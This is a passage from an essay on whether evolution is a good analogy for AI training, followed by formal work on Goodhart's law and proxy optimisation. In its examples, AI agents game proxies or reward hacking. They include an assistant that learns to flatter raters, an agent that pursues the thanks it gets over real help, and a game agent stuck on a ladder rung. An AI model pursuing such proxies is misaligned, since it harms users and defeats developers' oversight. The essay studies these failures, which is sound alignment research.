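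Birth rates today look lowest when compared with how many children people could have. African women averaged 6.5 births in 1950, as Pew Research Center also reports, with far less food and medicine than Europeans have now. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, even though Aris puts this year's budget for encouraging marriage and parenthood at close to 7 billion Singapore dollars. If people used wealth to maximise their descendants, birth rates in rich countries would be far higher.

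But wealth is not the whole explanation. The United Nations describes the links between fertility and both income and education as robust but indirect, working through things like later marriage and contraception. Every income group now includes countries with fertility below 2.1 births per woman. According to the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility has recently fallen most outside the rich countries and among women with little money or schooling. They found that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern.

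A defender of Cannell could say that the attainable maximum is unknowable. If our ancestors had wanted children more strongly, they might have put less effort into the other things that led to farming and industry, and there might now be fewer people. This is possible, but nobody can test it. It also concerns the design of human drives thousands of years ago, and doesn't explain why people who already have the benefits of industry stop at one or two children.

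Hundreds of millions of people use contraception to deliberately separate sex from reproduction, as TekhneMakre says. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023) counted 874 million women using modern methods in 2021, or 46% of all women aged 15 to 49. In 2024, nearly 78% of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* (2025). But many users are only postponing a child, so the figures don't show how many descendants they will have.

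Birth figures are also a poor measure of how many children people want. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, while unintended pregnancies remain common in high-fertility countries. Some of the gap between how many children people have and how many they could raise therefore comes from obstacles such as housing costs or the lack of a partner, rather than indifference to children. But even people who had all the children they wanted would usually have far fewer than they could raise.

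### Sperm donation, wealth and status

Sperm donation is the clearest test of whether individual men aim to have more descendants, because it lets a man have children without having to raise them. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating. Most men never try to donate. Allan Pacey and colleagues reported in 2023 on more than 11,000 men who had applied to a sperm bank in Denmark and the United States. The bank accepted fewer than 4% of them, and more than half withdrew.

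Most men couldn't have hundreds of children this way, as the Dutch case might suggest, because few applicants are accepted and there would be far too few recipients if all men tried. But a man whose goal was fitness would at least apply and see the process through, and lack of opportunity doesn't easily explain why so few men do.

Sperm banks are too recent for selection to have produced a desire to use them. The pursuit of status is much older, so it is a fairer test of whether an inherited drive still leads to children. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016), Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 46 studies. Men with more wealth, influence, strength or hunting skill had greater reproductive success, with an average correlation of 0.19. The link is real but modest, with status accounting for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success.

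In rich countries, the link between wealth and number of children has weakened for men and reversed for some women. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet, in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (2008), found that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more often childless. Women with higher incomes had fewer. Across the societies they compared, wealth helped men's reproduction least in industrial countries and most in subsistence societies where rich men could have several wives. The desire for wealth is therefore a poorer proxy for fitness than it was for our ancestors, and for many women it now reduces fitness.

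Having fewer children could still be good for one's genes if it made those children so successful that they left more grandchildren. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Small families produced richer and better-educated descendants, especially when the parents were well off to begin with, but not more of them. Having fewer children therefore raised the family's status over several generations but not its fitness, which the drive for status once increased.

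### How genes keep brains in line

These failures are recent, and animals' drives have mostly served their genes well for more than 500 million years. Some evolutionary psychologists therefore propose that AI researchers study how genes, which are slow and can't perceive anything, keep much faster and more capable brains working on their behalf. A brain that learns from reward needs some built-in standard of success. If an early sea animal had found it rewarding to swim towards predators, learning would have made it more likely to be eaten.

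Selection seems never to have produced animals that are rewarded according to a single general measure of fitness. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they couldn't learn from such a reward. A single measure would also be easy to cheat. A male whose only sexual drive was to ejaculate near females of his species could satisfy it without mating. Animals instead have many specialised drives for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and so on, as Cosmides and Tooby describe. When a gazelle sees good grass near a lion, hunger and fear compete, and the stronger drive determines what it does. One proposal is that developers should likewise divide alignment into separate problems, so that a household robot's care for children and its resistance to hackers would each have their own solution.

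The same researchers warn against taking too much comfort from this record. Living animals descend from the small minority whose rewards worked, and an enormous number of others died with rewards that didn't. People could not safely fail that often with powerful AI. Specialised drives also protect an animal only against the kinds of cheating its ancestors could try. Human sexual desire involves much more than the crude rule in the example, but contraception still lets people satisfy it without having children.

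## The case that evolution resembles reward design, not training

Newborn babies like sweet tastes, but people come to want ice cream by eating it. Several AI alignment researchers, chiefly Steven Byrnes, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, think that the usual comparison between evolution and AI training leaves out this learning. In their view, genes specify the taste buds, the circuits that make sweetness rewarding and the rules by which a brain learns. A person's desires then develop from these and from experience over a lifetime. If they are right, evolution resembles writing a training program more than training a model, and the gap between human desires and fitness is evidence about the design of training programs.

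### A taste for sugar as an inner failure

The argument that evolution shows trained systems will miss their objective assumes that natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, fitness to the training score, and the human brain to the trained network.

Animals whose brains pursued sweetness left more descendants as long as sweetness came with energy. When brains of the same design encountered soft drinks and calorie-free sweeteners, they skillfully kept pursuing sweetness. Selection had always counted descendants, so the fault lies in the brain's goal, which had only coincided with what selection counted. That is a failure of inner alignment, like the maze-running agent that learned to seek red things. The warning for AI developers is that training on even a perfect objective might produce a system that pursues something else.

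### The same taste as an outer failure

Suppose an engineer wants people to have as many descendants as possible. She can't supervise them, so she has to write a program that will run without her. She gives the brain a general ability to learn and decides what it will find rewarding. Since people need energy, she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and connects it to the brain's reward circuits, with a second system to turn the reward down after a big meal. She tests the design on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and leaves it to run for 100,000 years.

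A child in a modern city has the same program. When the child eats ice cream, the detector responds, and the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the ice cream. The child soon asks for it by name. Learning has worked as the engineer intended, because the child wants the thing that brought the reward. The engineer's mistake was to reward sweetness when she cared about nourishment and, ultimately, descendants. If evolution is the engineer, the taste for sugar is a failure of outer alignment.

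The engineer is fictional, like the economists' principal, and has almost the same job. In Rayo and Robson's model, Nature also chooses what an organism will like and then leaves it alone. But their organism has all its tastes at birth, while the engineer's people have to learn most of theirs.

Byrnes gives a version of this mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training the AI, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult corresponds to the trained AI. Evolution corresponds to the human programmers.

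| | Training mapping | Engineer mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and tuning the code |
| Fitness | The objective used in training | What the engineers want |
| Liking for sweetness | A goal that training produced | Part of the reward function |
| Learning during a lifetime | Something the trained model does | Training |
| Growing up in a modern city | Use in new conditions | A new training run on new data |
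| Wanting ice cream | An old goal in a new place | A new goal, learned from reward |

The fifth row matters most to Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Alignment researchers want to know how a system behaves when developers train it in one environment and use it in another. Nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savannah, so modern people and their distant ancestors are two groups of learners with different training. Two such groups will usually differ more than a single learner does after its environment changes. Treating the human case as a single system that changed its behaviour would therefore make trained systems look less stable than they are.

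Byrnes also doubts the training mapping because of how people are likely to build advanced AI. The mapping would hold only if an automated search designed the whole learning algorithm and the developers had little idea how it worked. Byrnes points out that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. These algorithms rest on a few general principles, and each takes so much computation to run that testing huge numbers of them is impractical. Automated search is better suited to something like an image classifier, which runs in a fraction of a second but is too complicated for anyone to write by hand. Byrnes adds that engineers who wanted to copy flying animals studied wings and aerodynamics rather than running thousands of generations of competing flying machines.

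### Why genes reward sweetness and not nourishment

The engineer could have avoided her mistake by rewarding people whenever they thought about eating something nourishing. Turner argues that genes can't do this. They can wire up a taste bud because taste buds grow in a predictable place, but the concept of nourishment forms during life, somewhere in the cortex, and its location and form vary from person to person. *The heritability of human values* quotes Turner's example of the idea of death. The genome can't locate that idea in a finished brain, so it can't simply attach fear to it. The brains of congenitally blind people organise themselves quite differently, so a circuit that relied on finding a concept in a fixed place would miss it.

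The amount of information involved supports the same conclusion. A comment on the same essay estimates that describing the inborn reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses, or some 4 billion synapses for each gene.

Turner's conclusion may be too strong. A genome could in principle store a few compressed patterns typical of a tree, for example, and have the growing brain attach a reward to whichever cells responded to them most. The essay itself objects that human values are partly heritable, but heritability is weak evidence against Turner's conclusion. A gene that made sweetness slightly more rewarding would make a love of dessert run in families, even though the gene encodes nothing about dessert. The engineer mapping requires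 only that people learn most of their particular desires, which is hard to dispute.

### What passes on, and who can step in

In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on some of what they learn by teaching their children. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small changes a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the gene pool once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, human culture still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. That figure treats one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is a guess, but culture would still be faster even if the guess were wrong by a large factor.

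Pope attributes the leap in human ability, which Soares treats as a precedent for AI, to culture. Brains had always learned quickly, but they lost nearly everything they learned until culture began to preserve it. Gradient descent has no comparable loss to stop, because each step starts from the parameters left by the last one. Pope says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards took no account of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that nests one learning process inside another, used only 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one, and later work removed almost all of the inner computation with little loss of performance.

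This is a good explanation of the human leap, but other explanations are possible. Pope allows that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, and expects people to have more chance to experiment along the way. Agents that work for hours on a hard problem also do a lot of thinking that no training step corrects, so they are somewhat closer to Pope's conditions than the chatbots of 2023 were.

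Selection also conveys less information about what counts as success than gradient descent can. When half of each generation leaves no offspring, selection produces one yes-or-no result for everything an individual did in its life, so a person who chose food well and mates badly gets no separate feedback on each. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter after every batch of examples, and when the examples are text, each word provides a separate correction.

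Unlike natural selection, AI developers can also watch a system as it learns and change its reward partway through. But this works only if they notice a problem in time and the system behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere.

Finally, our ancestors never encountered the concept of genetic fitness, the true objective. None of them could care about it more than their neighbours did, so selection could not favour caring about it. A language model's training text does describe what people want, but it describes flattery and fraud in equal detail, and a reward may fit those concepts as well as the intended one.

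### Dogs, tigers and pugs

Some researchers would compare AI training with selective breeding instead. Zack Davis's optimist used dogs to argue that people can learn which training produces which goals. The fuller argument is that breeders have a kind of control that human learners lack. People can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, and brains often reward cruelty and cheating. A breeder can choose which conduct to favour and which surroundings to test it in, even when the result, such as a teacup poodle, would never have survived in the wild. AI developers have the same freedom, and they can also make fine-grained corrections, as a learning brain can but a breeder can't. Natural selection has neither of these important advantages.

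Dog breeding is a fairly encouraging example. People selected dogs for getting along with humans, and most breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. An optimistic conjecture is that if careful people bred humans for friendliness in the same way, the people they produced would stay friendly until they were far more capable than anyone is now. But it isn't clear what a dog with superhuman intelligence would do, and it might decide that its ideal owner wasn't human.

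A more general worry is that developers shape an AI only in the respects that their tests measure. Selection for concealment shaped tigers in a similar way. Their prey see orange and green as much the same colour, so tigers could be hidden from prey while being bright orange to human eyes. Tigers didn't have to hide from people, so selection didn't act on how they looked to people. Breeding has had unexpected results even with a familiar animal and a clear aim, as when breeding pugs for flat faces also made it hard for them to breathe.

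Defenders of current methods answer that an AI's untested traits won't be arbitrary, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their training. This does make training different from picking a mind at random, but the tiger's colour isn't arbitrary either. Mammals can't make green pigment, so orange was the easiest colour that would hide the tiger from its prey. A preference for simple solutions helps developers only when the simplest solution is the one they intended.

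### "You do get what you train for"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack the evolutionary argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They agree that evolution and gradient descent both adjust parameters step by step to suit an objective, but say the similarity basically stops there. Evolution works on a genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that the organism learns. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It would be no surprise if the outer objective were a poor guide to that network's quirks, but this would tell us little about how well one can predict a network from its own objective and data.

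They think human learning is a much closer parallel. If everyone in a child's culture considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can confidently predict that the child will too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for".

The example is less reassuring than they suggest. In medieval Europe, the Church condemned charging interest, and merchants disguised it as fees and currency exchange. People absorbed the rule, but many also learned to satisfy its wording while doing what it was meant to prevent. Children are also born with social instincts that make them care what others think, and an AI may have no counterpart to these.

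Barnett and colleagues also object that the theory can't be tested. If good behaviour is no evidence of good motives, because a system with strange motives would behave well too, then no observation of present systems could count against the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The objection is fair where Yudkowsky and Soares claim near certainty, since a theory that fits every result can't justify that much confidence. But the coworker is a poor comparison. People trust coworkers partly because they know a lot about human beings, and they would find it harder to judge a coworker who had been rewarded thousands of times for seeming generous.

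Readers of the essay also objected that a logical argument about systems that don't exist yet can still be sound, and that sceptics tend to dismiss failures produced in the laboratory as artificial. In response to the essay's claim that the misbehaviour of current models looks human rather than alien, they argued that human-like motives would not make an AI safe, because a human with superhuman power would also be dangerous.

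### Whether one case is enough

Many who use the evolutionary example say that the critics have mistaken its purpose, which was only to show that selecting strongly for something need not produce a mind that wants it. One clear case is enough to show that, whether genes shaped human desires directly or through rewards and learning.

This reply succeeds, because the engineer wanted descendants and got people who want ice cream and use contraception. That is a failure whatever we call it, and a developer whose AI does something terrible won't care much which kind of alignment failed. But the reply shows only that such failures are possible, whereas Pope's comparisons bear on how often they happen and how large they will be. The reply also makes the example less important than its prominence suggests. Once someone accepts that such failures are possible, they can learn more about AI from the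 details of gradient descent than from the details of human evolution.

### Rewards are hard to write

A better reply accepts that evolution resembles an engineer designing rewards, but denies that this is comforting. If people like ice cream because it brought them reward, the obvious remedy for AI is not to reward bad actions, but that requires foreseeing what the rewards will encourage. The imaginary engineer would gladly have followed this advice. She chose sensible rewards for the savannah, but could not have foreseen soft drinks, or people exploring video games from an armchair because she had made exploration rewarding. She would have been even more surprised that people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. AI developers often can't even read their own reward function, because it may be a second neural network that has learned to predict human ratings.

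Byrnes is the clearest example of someone who rejects the analogy between evolution and training but remains worried. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems whichever way people build advanced AI, and claims to have no idea which way would be safer. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes predicts a return to AI agents that learn mainly from reward, as the game-playing systems of the 2010s did, and asks researchers to work out which rewards would be safe. The companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, describes the aim as agents that do not pursue power ruthlessly. Byrnes claims some progress but no complete answer. The main encouragement is that evolution seems to have already produced one such reward function, human social instincts, although nobody yet knows the general principle behind its success.

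In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues against first writing a reward that captures what people want and then getting the AI to care only about that reward. Turner regards reward as a chisel that shapes how a system thinks. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

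People also don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. Turner's correction is useful because it implies that a flawed reward might still produce a good character and that a flawless one might not, so developers would have to predict what values a reward will produce. The engineer mapping therefore also has an inner gap, between what a learner finds rewarding and what it ends up valuing.

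### What each mapping predicts

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it whenever users rate its answers highly. The engineer mapping predicts that if users rate flattery highly, the assistant will learn to flatter them during training, where the company can observe the flattery and correct it by changing what it rewards.

Under the training mapping, the failure would be harder to see. Even if the ratings were perfect, the assistant might come to want something that merely accompanied good answers, such as users saying thank you at the end of a conversation. It would behave well as long as helping was the best way to get thanked. If it later gained the power to create simulated users who thanked it all day, it might lose interest in the real ones. Better ratings wouldn't prevent this, so the company would need either training situations in which good answers went unthanked or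 bad ones were thanked, or a way to inspect the assistant's goals directly.

The training mapping supports Soares's warning about greater ability, while under the engineer mapping the relevant evidence comes from individual lives. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use enormous power to get rid of them, so values that form through experience may survive a large gain in ability. This evidence is also limited, because nobody has ever gained as much power as the argument assumes.

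The risk of a system acquiring new wrong goals depends on whether it keeps learning after release. If its parameters are fixed and it receives no more rewards, it can't acquire a new taste as a child does for ice cream, so any wrong goal must already be there. If it keeps learning from a reward function its makers wrote earlier, each new invention could give it a desire they didn't foresee. Byrnes considers continual learning a very plausible route to advanced AI, and in that case the engineer mapping is the more alarming of the two.

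Language models blur the distinction because they can learn a task from their input text even while their parameters stay fixed. Training has thus produced a learner, much as evolution did, which makes the training mapping stronger than its critics usually allow. An experiment could help distinguish the two mappings. If researchers reward only the right behaviour throughout training, and the system still competently pursues something else in new conditions, a badly written reward can't be the explanation.

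## When maximising a proxy harms the true objective

An agent can end up pursuing a proxy because its reward was badly written or because training gave it a stand-in for the intended goal. Sometimes this does little harm. A step count is a crude measure of health, but someone who tries to raise it will probably get healthier for a while. Several researchers have tried to work out when pursuing a proxy stops helping and starts to do damage. Their models don't depend on how the agent got its goal, so they apply to both animals and trained networks.

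### Rats' tails and Goodhart's law

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people began to notice live rats without tails, perhaps spared to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the payments ended, they set the animals free, and the city had more rats than ever.

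Economists call this kind of outcome Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

John and colleagues argue more generally that whenever a principal rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy, this creates a pressure that makes the proxy worse. This happens when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that don't serve the true objective. Killing rats and breeding them both produce tails, but only killing them reduces the number of rats. Agents look for the easiest way to score well, which often serves only the proxy. Typists at Lincoln Electric, who were paid by the keystroke, apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

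Maximising a proxy can harm the true objective even when nobody cheats deliberately. In 1920 Carl Hartman watched 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test of quality, with speed as the proxy. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one. The benefit of doing so is limited, because an infant that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, just like one that loses the race.

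John and colleagues distinguish pressure towards proxy failure from actual failure. A proxy can stay reliable if agents have no way to raise it without also serving the objective. It can also stay informative while it inflates, as when every student's grades go up but the best students still get the highest ones. Selection on the principal is another safeguard. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, and genes that build badly misguided animals die out with them. John and colleagues also expect the pressure to grow with the complexity of the system, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

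In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, one of some 20 commentaries that accompanied their article, Pernu (2024) objects that the account isn't fully general, because whether a proxy has failed depends on one's viewpoint. An addict's drug use looks like a failure in light of the addict's long-term plans, but the dopamine system that drives it is responding as it always does.

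This is a fair point, and John and colleagues had partly accepted it in advance. They hold that nobody can identify a proxy failure without first specifying a goal, and they use aspartame as an example. It tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so its sweetness is a misleading sign of energy. That is a failure if the goal is to find energy, but a success for the people who choose aspartame because they want sweetness without the calories. The objection is much weaker once everyone agrees on the objective, which in the evolutionary case is fitness.

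Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) say in their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, that the commentaries confirmed that all these cases share one core phenomenon. But we can't tell from a collection of similar cases when the pressure will make a proxy fail. Many of the cases also involve a conflict of interest. The people of Hanoi wanted money, and paying for tails might have worked well enough if they had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. Proxies might therefore seem harmless for an agent with no rival interests.

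### What a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) shows that this suspicion is wrong. The agent in their model has only one goal, which is to maximise what its principal specified.

The model describes the world as a list of features, each with a numerical value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some, perhaps because nobody could measure the rest. The features all use resources from one limited budget, and each has a minimum value.

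Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose one of the omitted features were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

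In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. At first the measure encourages useful work. But time is limited, and the count ignores originality and significance, so the staff eventually publish many versions of the same paper.

Neth also points out that the proof doesn't require the true objective to depend on what the proxy measures, so it covers proxies that are only correlated with the objective. Suppose an animal needs nourishment but maximises sweetness, and the effort it spends finding one leaves less for the other. If it can maximise sweetness completely, it will end up with as little nourishment as possible, however closely the two were correlated before. The agent itself breaks the correlation by diverting resources from whatever its goal leaves out.

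### Happiness and beauty

An omitted feature at its minimum sounds bad, but whether it is depends on what the agent gained in exchange. Neth uses an example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore requires twice the resources of the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each of the two features, with a true utility of 6.64. The agent that maximises x ends up near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25.

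Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). Some resources are unused at that point, so the agent can begin by increasing x without reducing y. After that, it has to give up y to get more x. The table shows this route.

| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility rises, then falls well below where it started, while the proxy improves at every step. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x means losing two units of y. An observer who saw only the proxy would not know that true utility had fallen.

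If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, with a true utility of 4, the agent can raise x to 4 before it has to reduce y. True utility rises to 6, then falls to 4.25 as before. Maximising the proxy leaves the world slightly better than it started, but loses about seven eighths of the gain made along the way.

### Too weak and too strong

A condition for proxy failure should distinguish these two starting points, but compactness, the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, does not. Compactness holds if, for every level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level within the budget form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' minimum values. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings true utility below the chosen level.

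Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, maximising any proxy that omits something can eventually reduce true utility to any chosen level or lower, however low that level is. For each such proxy and level, there is an omitted feature for which this will happen if the feature can fall far enough.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because of this proviso. Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty, but an agent that starts at (2, 2) does no harm overall, because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it that low to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and true utility would fall to about −5.7. Compactness doesn't limit how far a feature can fall, so it doesn't determine whether the agent will do harm overall.

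Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than a certain level, all the states within the budget reach that level, and the set of those states is unbounded once the minimum values are ignored, so compactness fails. Neth illustrates this by rescaling true utility to between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which preserves the ranking of states. The agent still goes to the same corner, and the corner is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds.

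This second criticism is particularly damaging when the result is applied to evolution. An organism can't have fewer than zero offspring, so expected offspring has a lower limit and never satisfies compactness. Animals can ruin their reproductive prospects by pursuing a proxy too far, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee doesn't cover these cases.

### Balance

Neth proposes two better conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to any of these states, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum.

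The Actual Balance condition compares the outcome with the present state instead of the ideal one. It requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than if the agent had done nothing.

Actual Balance holds at the starting point (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). A world without beauty has a true utility of at most 4.25, which is worse than the 6 at (3, 3) but better than the 4 at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best state always includes some beauty.

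A proxy can also omit something valuable without doing any harm. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Any amount of x is worth half as much as the same amount of y and uses eight times as much of the budget. The best state has no x, so an agent that maximises y alone reaches it.

The balance conditions also assume less about value. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, while compactness depends on the numerical values assigned to them. One objection is that Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved that the omitted features end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds little except that this would be worse than the present. But it is still useful to check whether a proxy omits anything whose complete loss no other gain could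 make up for. For an animal that wanted only food, safety from predators would be an example.

These results describe where maximisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. A weak agent may never get past the early stage, when the proxy and true utility rise together. In the table, an agent that could raise x only to 3.58 would look perfectly aligned, while a more powerful agent would go on to (4.25, 0), even with the same goal. This fits the worry of Yudkowsky and Soares that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one.

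The model also assumes that the agent controls everything. If droughts, rivals and other people's plans keep changing the features, the agent may never fully deplete any of them. These outside changes would have protected our ancestors better than they protect people who can reshape their surroundings.

### Changing the proxy before it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy as circumstances change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained from spending a little more of the budget on it. At (4, 2), for example, resources spent on beauty add four times as much true utility as resources spent on happiness. With many features, the principal would build a new proxy from the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, hold the others constant, and repeat as the sensitivities change. The agent then makes trade-offs only between a feature that currently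 matters a lot and one that matters little. They prove that, given compactness, this leads to the best attainable state.

Neth replies that the principal would need to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true utility. A principal that could do that would hardly need a proxy. It would also have to hold the other features constant, which is difficult if it can't observe them. Using several proxies at once can help, but they may all omit the same unmeasured feature.

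Neth's own suggestion requires less knowledge. The principal only needs to notice whether things are getting better or worse, stop the agent when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy. On the route that starts at (2, 2), this would stop the agent near (4, 2), with a true utility of 6. The method can't guarantee the best outcome, and it relies on the damage showing up promptly. True utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, in which case stopping the agent could be a mistake.

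Employers often solve the problem another way, by making less depend on the proxy. According to John and colleagues, economic models repeatedly show that the easier a measure is to distort, the less an employee's pay should depend on it. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. But an employee on a fixed wage has other reasons to do the job, whereas an agent that cares only about its proxy would have no reason to do anything if the proxy were removed.

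### Treating a means as an end

Maximising a proxy can harm the true objective even if the proxy leaves out nothing that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a good assistant would look for a healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes eating vegetables for an end in itself will keep serving them.

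Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much damage this kind of mistake can do. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, which has a reward of 0. The instrumental state is a necessary step towards the goal and has a reward of −1. The terminal state is the goal and has a large reward, M.

At each step the agent can try to move on or stay where it is. If it tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. Moving on from the instrumental state always takes it to the terminal state, which is the goal, and from there it always returns to the common state. It can therefore stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, but it can't stay at the goal.

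The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average reward per step of

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

If ε is 0.01 and M is 200, that is about 1.95. The worst policy reaches the instrumental state and stays there, for an average of −1.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward, which the agent gets for being there, from its value, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible. More exactly, the value is the expected sum of present and future rewards, after subtracting the best long-run average reward from each. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value because the goal is one step away.

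A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

(1 − β)r + βV

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The table applies the definition to the same example, with β = 0.02 and value measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
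| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 195.1 | 2.9 |
| Terminal | 200 | 198.0 | 200.0 |

The proxy still rewards the goal almost 70 times as much as the instrumental state. But if an agent always moves on, it averages only about 2 units of proxy reward per step, because it spends nearly all its time in the common state trying to get out. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets 2.9 at every step. An agent that maximises this proxy will therefore stay there forever and earn an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible. In this example, any degree of conflation above about 1.5% has the same result.

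The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They attribute this sensitivity to two properties of the environment:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

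The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties. A player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from human judgements. This reward gave the agent credit for getting close to the key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Professional therapists ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. An AI that earned reward for each short success might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would no longer need it.

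Conflating reward with value is an easy mistake when the reward is learned from people's choices. Someone choosing between two cars thinks about how the cars will age, so the choice reflects value as well as immediate reward. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people judge only the rewards within the behaviour they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and also consider what will follow, this method learns each state's value instead of its reward, conflating the two completely. With longer examples, it learns some mixture of the two.

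The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real cases. They leave a more general result to later work. Still, the example shows that rewarding useful steps can do more harm than making an agent a little inefficient.

### Why a taste for the means can still be right

Rayo and Robson proved that an animal with a built-in taste for a means, such as food, can make exactly the right choice. This is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' result because the agent has different opportunities in the two models.

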